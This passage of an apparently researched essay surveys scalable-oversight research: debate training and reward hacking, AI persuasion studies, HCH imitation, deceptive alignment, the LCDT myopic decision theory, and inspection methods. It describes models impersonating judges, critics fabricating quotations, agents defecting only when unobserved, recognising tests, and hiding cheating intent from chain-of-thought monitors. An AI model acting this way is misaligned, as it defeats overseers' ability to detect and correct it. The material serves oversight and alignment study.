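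The researchers compared this with a reward for correct answers. With that reward, the model's explanations on reading questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. On programming tasks, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence was more justified. The harm came from the imperfect reward, which is also the weakness of max-HCHᴬ, where a program maximizes its rating.

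In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this kind of cheating. (RLAIF uses an AI judge in place of human raters, and reward hacking means getting more reward without doing the task better.) One model plays both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model from Google's Gemini family then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers know the right answers but use them only to measure the results of debate training, not in the training itself.

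When Alice was trained without Bob, she learned to cheat. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without him and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. The gain of two points is modest, but her accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability is more useful than the gain, because on a question with no answer key nobody can tell when training has started to make her less accurate.

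Bob didn't become honest, though. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but he soon stopped because he was rewarded for beating Alice. When the researchers didn't limit the length of his critiques, he won almost every debate by writing a great deal. They solved this with a word limit. They think "hacking the judge is the default outcome" unless something restrains the players.

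With an even weaker judge, Bob was plainly deceptive, making up quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's solutions were still more accurate than they were without a critic, and they improved again when she could reply to him. Users who see only her solution may be able to tolerate a dishonest Bob, but he would be much more dangerous if they also read the debate and believed him.

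Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever debater it favoured. Bob improved slowly, although the same model learned quite well to recognise correct solutions when the researchers trained it to do only that. Persuading this judge of the truth was therefore harder than recognising it, which is a problem for a scheme that depends on lies being easy to refute.

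In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. They leave for later work the case where a model has learned harmful behaviour instead of reading it in a prompt.

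According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy also rose in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Their model could already solve most of its problems before training, which may explain some of the difference.

### How close is this to optimal play?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, a substitute for training that takes less compute. This method generates many solutions and keeps the one the judge rates highest. For each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof, the researchers used debaters such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then calculated how accurate the judge's favourite would be when chosen from up to 20 of those solutions.

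On the programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic solved this, but picking the most damaging critiques had no clear further benefit. A round of rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but made results worse on the formal proofs.

This seems to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. They concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The most likely explanation for the difference is that picking the best of at most 20 solutions puts far less pressure on the judge than a long training run does. During training, Alice has time to learn how to beat a fixed critic, but in best-of-N she doesn't. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic may matter only once the other debater has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

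Even this small game tree took about 52,500 model calls and cost 500 dollars per problem. Adding another round, with 20 replies to every rebuttal, would take about a million calls and cost 10,000 dollars at the same prices. Each further level would multiply the cost in the same way, so a ten-level debate would be too expensive to explore by brute force.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debating prompts over 15 generations, keeping those that won most often. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but the paper calls this "relatively weak evidence" about optimal play. That seems right, because a trend among ordinary debaters could reverse once debaters can find arguments that would persuade any judge. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Elasky and colleagues summarise, compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger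 one. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the other system got stronger.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol in which Alice bets against Bob's probabilities. They trained two models with about a billion parameters each, which is tiny by current standards, to break claims about long passages into subclaims. They report that the models exploited Bob's weaknesses as an estimator or settled into play that revealed nothing, and they argue that the models' small size isn't the only reason for these failures.

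That conclusion is hard to draw from models this small, which may be too weak to split up a question about a long story. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match the verdicts of larger AI models, whereas the theory rewards him for whatever Alice loses. Their experiment does show that training may not find good strategies even when a proof shows they exist, a possibility that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open.

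### How far can AI systems move people?

In a debate, an opponent can answer a misleading speech. Without an opponent, AI systems can already persuade people more effectively than expert humans can, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

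The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research each and could win up to £1,000. Their conversations moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject, and conversations with the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

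The advantage seems to come from volume. AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

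This is some evidence for keeping messages short, as Udell proposes for HCH and as Kenton and colleagues had to do with Bob. But an AI system that wrote about 55 words at a time still persuaded people as much as the coached debaters did. Christiano's limit of six words is much stricter, and this experiment provides no evidence about messages that short.

The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. That is more reassuring for politics than for debate, where the judge gives a verdict straight away.

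In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and an AI system raised it by 21. So persuasion changed what people did with real money as well as the opinions they reported, although the sums were small.

### What would test question-ignoring?

Collman's judge knows the right answer but votes for something else. An experiment that measures only how often judges pick the right answer can't identify him, because it counts his vote as a mistake. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) points out that earlier debate experiments generally used that measure.

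Most of the experiments also give Bob little opportunity. Judges choose between two set answers, or decide whether one answer is correct, and the debaters know nothing as valuable as his plan to save the world. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, but the debaters still argued about the question. The closest case to a rewarded non-answer is in Kenton and colleagues' work, where Alice, when she had no critic, sometimes declared a problem flawed and got a high reward. She was fooling the judge, though, and had nothing more valuable than a solution to offer.

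A direct test needs a judge who has something real to gain by breaking the rules. The donation experiment suggests a way to arrange that. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and each debater may write only a few words. Alice answers "4". Bob truthfully writes that the researchers will give £50 to Save the Children if he wins. The judge's instructions are to choose the better answer to the question.

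The researchers would also ask each judge privately which debater answered correctly, with no money depending on the reply. If Alice answered correctly but a judge votes for Bob, he is ignoring the question on purpose if he privately names Alice, and confused if he names Bob. The researchers could vary the donation from one pound to several thousand to measure how much good a judge must be able to do before he breaks his instructions, which is the cost c in the inequality for the judge's choice.

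But Collman's judge votes for Bob mainly to influence later training, and a donation doesn't test that motive. To test it, the researchers could train a model on the verdicts and tell the judges so. Instead of answering, Bob would give a useful warning, such as that a common medicine is unsafe, and judges would see both replies in full whoever won. A comparison group would judge the same debates knowing that their verdicts wouldn't be used for training. If judges vote for Bob more often when their votes affect training, they are probably trying to get more warnings like his.

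A further experiment could train debaters to give open-ended answers under a tight word limit, without suggesting that anyone change the subject. If Collman is right, the debaters should slowly shift from direct answers to other advice as they come to know more than their judges. The experiment would be expensive because it needs debaters who know things the judges badly need to hear, and judges who are either human or AIs that care about consequences as people do.

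In the experiments with donations and warnings, the researchers supply the valuable information themselves. If hardly any judges voted for Bob even when thousands of pounds were at stake, that would count heavily against Collman's argument. If most judges voted for him, that would show that they are willing to ignore the question, but not that real debaters will often have information valuable enough to make judges ignore it.

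## Can we tell a model that imitates HCH from one that only appears to?

Suppose a company has trained a model by iterated amplification, and it answers every test question as the testers would expect HCH to. The testers still don't know whether it imitates HCH or only appears to. Asking the model why it gave an answer is less useful than asking a judge in private why he voted for Bob, because a model that deceives its users has reason to lie about that too.

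### Three models with the same answers

The model may faithfully imitate a benign HCH, which is the hoped-for outcome. In that case, it outputs what HCH would output, for no further purpose, and the HCH it imitates doesn't deceive its users.

They may instead have a model that faithfully imitates a deceptive HCH. This model imitates HCH equally well, but the copies of Hugh have decided that some lies do good, or something in the tree has started working against the users.

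The trainers may instead have a deceptively aligned model with a goal of its own, such as getting more computers. It predicts HCH's answers and gives the same ones because the trainers would change it if it didn't.

All three will tell the city to build A, and for the same reasons. If the city later asks for a computer to run the trains, the deceptively aligned model may design one with a backdoor for its own use. The imitator of a deceptive HCH may do the same if the copies have concluded that they can't trust the council with the trains.

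| What the testers do | Faithful imitator of a benign HCH | Faithful imitator of a deceptive HCH | Deceptively aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions whose answers they know | Right answers | Right answers | Right answers |
| Compare its answers with those of a small tree of real people | Same answers | Same answers | Same answers |
| Offer a chance to deceive that looks like a test | Honest | Probably honest | Honest |
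| Offer a chance to deceive that looks real | Honest | Deceives if HCH would | Deceives if that serves its goal |

The "probably" in the third row depends on the people in the tree. If they expect somebody to test any model trained on their answers, they can be careful whenever a question looks like a test, and a faithful imitator will copy their caution.

Only the last row can expose a deceptive model, and it doesn't show whether the model has its own goal or is accurately imitating a deceptive HCH. The testers need to know which, because the remedies differ. More training on Hugh's answers might correct a model with its own goal, though it might also teach the model to hide that goal better. The same training would only make an imitator copy the deceptive HCH more exactly, so the trainers would have to change Hugh or the way the tree works instead.

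If a model lies, testers could check whether it is imitating HCH by running a real tree of people on the same question and seeing whether the tree tells the same lie. But a tree of a few dozen people can't do the work of a billion, so it may never reach the conclusions that led HCH to lie. Models also make ordinary mistakes, so an answer that differs from the tree's doesn't prove deception.

More tests help only if the model mistakes some of them for real use. If a deceptively aligned model recognises 99 per cent of tests and deceives whenever it thinks it is safe to do so, 100 independent tests have a 63 per cent chance of catching it. If it recognises 99.99 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent. In practice, tests aren't independent because the same few people write them, so a model that recognises one may be able to recognise them all.

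*LH-DECEPTION* points out that tests for deception are also usually limited to a single prompt, although deceptive strategies typically unfold over long interactions. It instead simulates one AI agent working through a series of connected tasks while another supervises it and gives feedback. A long series would give testers a better chance of noticing, say, that every estimate of A's costs errs in the same direction, but it wouldn't help if the model knew that the whole series was a test.

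### Forbidding more than deception

A deceptively aligned model has to plan ahead, because it gives the answers its trainers want now so that it can do something else later. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger tried to rule out this kind of planning rather than deception itself. They argue that defining deception well enough to catch every case would require a detailed understanding of what we want, which is almost the whole alignment problem. It may be easier to forbid something broader that includes deception, even if that also forbids some harmless behaviour.

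They chose to forbid planning through other agents. An agent that never does this is myopic in the sense they need, because it doesn't choose its actions for their effects on its overseers or on its own later choices.

Simpler kinds of short-sightedness don't work as well. One could stop an agent from planning more than an hour ahead, for example, but nobody knows what limit would give it enough time to be useful but not enough to deceive. Earlier work by Krueger and colleagues had shown that even rewarding an agent only for immediate results doesn't completely remove its incentive to sacrifice them for later ones.

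LCDT ("lonely" CDT) is a variant of causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent uses a diagram of what causes what to trace the effects of each possible action, then picks the action with the best effects. An LCDT agent first finds every path in the diagram from its action to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link before that decision. It then chooses as a CDT agent would, using what is left of the diagram.

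Suppose the agent is writing the city's report on the two designs and would like the city to build B. The council chooses B 20 per cent of the time after an honest report and 90 per cent of the time after a slanted one. A CDT agent would slant the report. An LCDT agent cuts the link between the report and the council's vote, so it needs some other way to estimate the vote. It uses a fixed guess about what it will write. If that guess is a 70 per cent chance of an honest report, it puts the chance of B at

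0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

whichever report it is considering. Slanting the report therefore gains it nothing.

The agent can still know that reports influence councils. It cuts the links only while choosing, so the rest of the time it can learn how the world works, including how people react to it.

It can also pursue long projects, as long as no decision stands between it and the result. For example, it might start building a paperclip factory because it guesses that its later self will continue the work. A commenter found it odd to call such an agent myopic, and someone suggested "selective myopia" in reply as a better name.

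### Two games that reward patience

Shimi and Hubinger tested LCDT on small problems, two of which reward deception.

In Iterated Imitation, the agent is supposed to copy a person over N rounds. In each round, they both choose between the same two actions. The agent scores 1 each time it matches the person, except in the last round, where a match scores a larger amount, V. The agent knows beforehand what the person will do in every round but the last. If the agent has failed in every earlier round, the person will copy whatever it does in the last one. Otherwise the person will choose at random.

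An agent that does its job expects

(N − 1) + V/2

and one that fails on purpose until the last round gets V. Failing pays if V is more than 2(N − 1). With ten rounds and a prize of 100, honest copying is worth 59 points and deliberate failure is worth 100, so a CDT agent fails nine times in a row.

An LCDT agent treats its failures as unconnected to the person's last choice. Each failure only loses it a point, so it copies the person correctly for nine rounds and is indifferent in the tenth.

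The game is an exaggerated version of the danger that a model in iterated amplification will push Hugh towards answers that are easy to predict. In a related problem, the agent can alter its own internal model of HCH. Unlike an LCDT agent, a CDT agent does so, because an HCH that gives the same answer to everything is very easy to match.

The other game, (N,M)-Deception, is closer to the situation of a deceptively aligned model. The agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect up to N times in training, where an overseer is watching, and then up to M times in deployment, where nobody is. It forgets each choice after making it, so it never knows how far through the game it is. If it defects in training, it scores 1 and the game ends. If it defects in deployment, it scores 4. If it always cooperates, it scores 0.

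With one choice of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p expects

p + 4p(1 − p) = 5p − 4p²

which is highest when p is 5/8. It then expects about 1.56 points, compared with 1 point if it always defects. (Shimi and Hubinger quote a probability of one-third. That is the usual answer to the puzzle they adapted, about a driver who can't remember which junction he has reached, but the original payoffs are different.) Patience is worth more when deployment lasts longer. With one choice in training and 100 in deployment, an agent that defects 5 per cent of the time expects about 3.8 points, and the overseer catches it only one time in twenty.

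An LCDT agent assumes its actions can't influence the overseer, so it expects nothing it does in training to make a difference. In deployment, defecting is worth 4 points. Since the agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment, it always defects, and the overseer catches it at the first opportunity.

Shimi and Hubinger want this result. A truly aligned AI would always cooperate, but this agent gains by defecting, and they would rather find that out in training. Hubinger says in the comments that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training, where the trainers can see and correct it. It isn't meant to produce an aligned agent.

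That depends on the overseer counting as an agent. A commenter imagined someone running a thousand copies of an LCDT agent and using a very simple program to reward them for a particular action. Since the program makes no decisions, the agent doesn't cut the link to it. If the agent thinks it is probably one of the copies, it may take the rewarded action. The commenter thought the same gap could make an LCDT agent behave strategically in (N,M)-Deception.

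Relaxing the rule doesn't look promising either. If the agent is allowed to plan through even one other decision before it starts cutting links, it goes back to failing deliberately in Iterated Imitation.

### Why HCH is the main use

An LCDT agent can't do most of the things people want from an assistant. It has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes the request won't affect what the person does. For the same reason, if a human rates its answers, it has no preference among them.

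An LCDT agent can still aim to match HCH's answer, because it can change its own answer without acting through anyone else's decision. None of the causal links that LCDT cuts affect the match, so the agent looks for the answer closest to HCH's. Hubinger argues that if HCH is aligned and competitive with other systems, an LCDT agent that imitates it is too.

One reader saw a contradiction here, because HCH plans ahead and an agent that imitates it has to think about those plans. The reply was that the agent considers them only to predict what HCH will say next. A biographer can work out why Napoleon invaded Russia without wanting to invade it himself, and the agent can likewise follow all of Hugh's plans for the transit system without caring which trains the city buys.

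If this works, trainers no longer have to worry about the last column of the table, but they do still have to worry about the middle one, because a model that faithfully imitates HCH also imitates its lies.

### What if HCH is the deceiver?

Shimi and Hubinger themselves ask, "What if HCH is deceptive", or hard to tell from an HCH that isn't. They credit this possibility to Collman, who raises a similar worry in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that nobody could tell a judge's principled decision from a manipulated one. They also ask what happens if HCH is running some other system, as the clerks did with their lookup table, and that system is deceptive.

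They don't claim that LCDT would prevent either. But they expect it to make the result safer in two ways.

First, an agent that has to predict HCH step by step should contain an explicit model of HCH, which people could study. They think this model would be easier to understand than a network that trainers found by searching for anything that behaves like HCH.

The second benefit applies to a model that can simulate many different systems, as some people think language models can. A myopic simulator has no incentive to steer its users towards whatever would be easiest to predict. Users could compare one simulated system with another, or drop one they distrusted, and the simulator wouldn't interfere.

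Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be honest. He added in the comments, calling it "a very small comfort", that even a simulator of a deceptive agent has no incentive to hide how its simulation works, so it would not try to stop people from understanding it.

It may be even smaller than that. The simulator has no reason to hide anything, but the people it simulates might. If a deceptive group of Hugh's copies expects somebody to read their messages, they will write messages that look innocent, and a faithful simulator will reproduce them. An inspector, like Udell's inspectors, would then be reading a record that may have been written to fool him. Unlike them, he could also look at the simulated Hugh's thoughts, if the simulation represents those thoughts in a form that anyone can read.

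### A black box in a wrapper

Collman doubted that it would. The agent has to run a model of HCH, but it doesn't have to understand it. Its whole diagram could be a question, a box labelled "HCH" and an answer, with an unreadable neural network in the box. The agent would then be a thin wrapper around the kind of model it was supposed to replace.

Shimi replied that a competitive agent would need a more detailed model than that. He thought even a detailed model should be easier to read than an ordinary network, because people would know which part of the diagram represented the human, and the diagram would show what caused what. An ordinary network could spread its model of Hugh across all its connections. But Shimi was talking about an agent programmed to use LCDT. He was much less sure about a network that had only learned to behave as if it used LCDT.

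Collman shared the intuition but saw no principled reason for it. If the diagram may treat a person as a single box, it could treat the whole of HCH as one too. If it may not, someone has to specify how finely it must divide a person, and a diagram of billions of tiny parts might be no clearer than a network. The part that represents Hugh could also be misleadingly small, because most of the computation might happen in a general model of human beings, with a few adjustments to turn the average person into Hugh. Collman thought any gain in clarity would come from using the right kind of diagram, and he wasn't sure that LCDT itself contributed much.

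He also found a way for an LCDT agent to mislead people without influencing their decisions. Suppose you are about to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wires behind them. You still press the button you chose, but it now does what the other one did. Similarly, an agent that wanted the city to build B could switch the designs attached to the two ballot options without influencing how the council votes.

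Shimi thought this would count as open misbehaviour rather than deception, because the agent would have no reason to conceal the wiring. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide it. But trainers can only correct the tricks they notice, so after enough rounds of correction, the remaining tricks will be hard to see, even though nobody designed them that way.

### Kites and simulated people

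LCDT also requires the agent to reason from inconsistent beliefs about the world. In Collman's example, you are flying a kite and the agent considers burning it. Burning the kite would change what you can do next, but the agent has to assume that its action has no effect on your decisions. So it may end up 99 per cent certain that the kite is gone and 80 per cent certain that you are still flying it.

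Hubinger was willing to accept this, since the agent reasons this way only when it chooses to and can still learn accurately at other times. Collman replied that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would assume its later self would give the same answers anyway. It might also do people enormous harm for a tiny gain if the harm came only through effects it ignored. Hubinger answered that trainers would notice the deletion and correct it, and that an agent whose only aim was to match HCH would have no such incentives.

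Collman accepted that LCDT removes the incentive to deceive, but he doubted that anything useful would be left. He pressed this objection in the case where Hubinger was most confident.

HCH consists of people, so an accurate simulation of it will presumably contain something like people, and these will count as agents. Suppose the LCDT agent is deciding how much computing power to give the simulated Hugh who estimates construction costs. With more power, that Hugh would reason better, and his answer would change every answer above him. But the agent cuts the links that lead into his decisions and those of the Hughs above him, so it ignores nearly everything that happens next, including most of the benefit. It may judge the adjustment worthless, or make a different one that ruins the simulation.

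Hubinger called this "a real concern". He pointed out that the difficulty comes from running agents inside the simulation, not from trying to match one. LCDT might therefore push the agent to predict HCH without simulating people, which he thought could be safer. He conceded that there might be no efficient way to do this.

Collman didn't see how there could be one. Let A(x) be what HCH says in response to x, and S(x) what the simulation says. If

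S(x) = A(x) for every x

then the simulation behaves exactly as HCH does. If HCH counts as an agent because of how it behaves, so does the simulation, whatever it is made of. One could avoid this by describing the simulation as a collection of small parts, none of which is an agent. But one could describe a city councillor in the same way, as a collection of cells, and then LCDT would no longer stop the agent from deceiving her.

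There seems to be no easy fix, because the test for agents has two conflicting requirements. It has to be broad enough to include every real person the model might deceive, however the model represents them, but narrow enough to exclude an accurate copy of a billion people. Shimi and Hubinger had already listed the first requirement as an open problem. They hoped that a model trained on human writing would learn the concept of an agent and apply it too broadly rather than too narrowly, since people tend to see agents everywhere. This would protect the councillor but worsen the problem with the simulation.

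Collman suggested letting the agent plan through certain other LCDT agents, but said it probably wouldn't work. Hubinger hoped for help from finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for working out what causes what, but the exchange ended without a solution.

### What inspectors can see

Even if LCDT were perfected, trainers would still have to find out whether their model uses it. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that an overseer could one day check both how the model makes decisions and the diagram it uses to make them, which would be a limited form of the universality that Christiano wants. A model that failed the check might still be harmless, because it could be myopic in some other way.

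An inspector who could follow a model's computations would check whether anything besides the prediction of Hugh's answer affects the output. In a deceptively aligned model, something else must, such as an estimate of whether anyone is checking. In a model that imitates a deceptive HCH, the output follows the prediction, and the predicted Hugh wants to mislead. Finding an estimate of whether anyone is checking wouldn't be enough to show that a model is deceptively aligned, since Hugh might also wonder about that. The inspector would have to find out whether the estimate affects the output in any way other than through the prediction of Hugh's answer.

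AI companies can already do a crude version of this. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, according to the system card it published with the model (2025). This suggests that the model's good behaviour in those tests depended partly on recognising them.

Anthropic researchers also tested inspection in a blind trial. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known faults in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three found it, using the model's internals, its training data and its conversations. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This suggests that access to more than a model's behaviour helps, but the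 researchers had planted the aim, and the training data contained strong clues to it. A model that developed its own aim while learning to imitate Hugh might leave no such clues.

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity. Many recent models work through a problem in words before they answer, and another model can check those words for signs of deception. A distilled model gives only its answer, but its designers could have it write out its reasoning first.

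A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. Trainers who want to use the reasoning as evidence therefore have to avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that looks good,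 which is hard if the reasoning is also part of the product they sell.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that this may not stay possible. Longer training that rewards only results could make the reasoning harder to read, and newer kinds of model might do much of their thinking without writing it out. Anyone checking an imitator of HCH would then have to rely on its internals.
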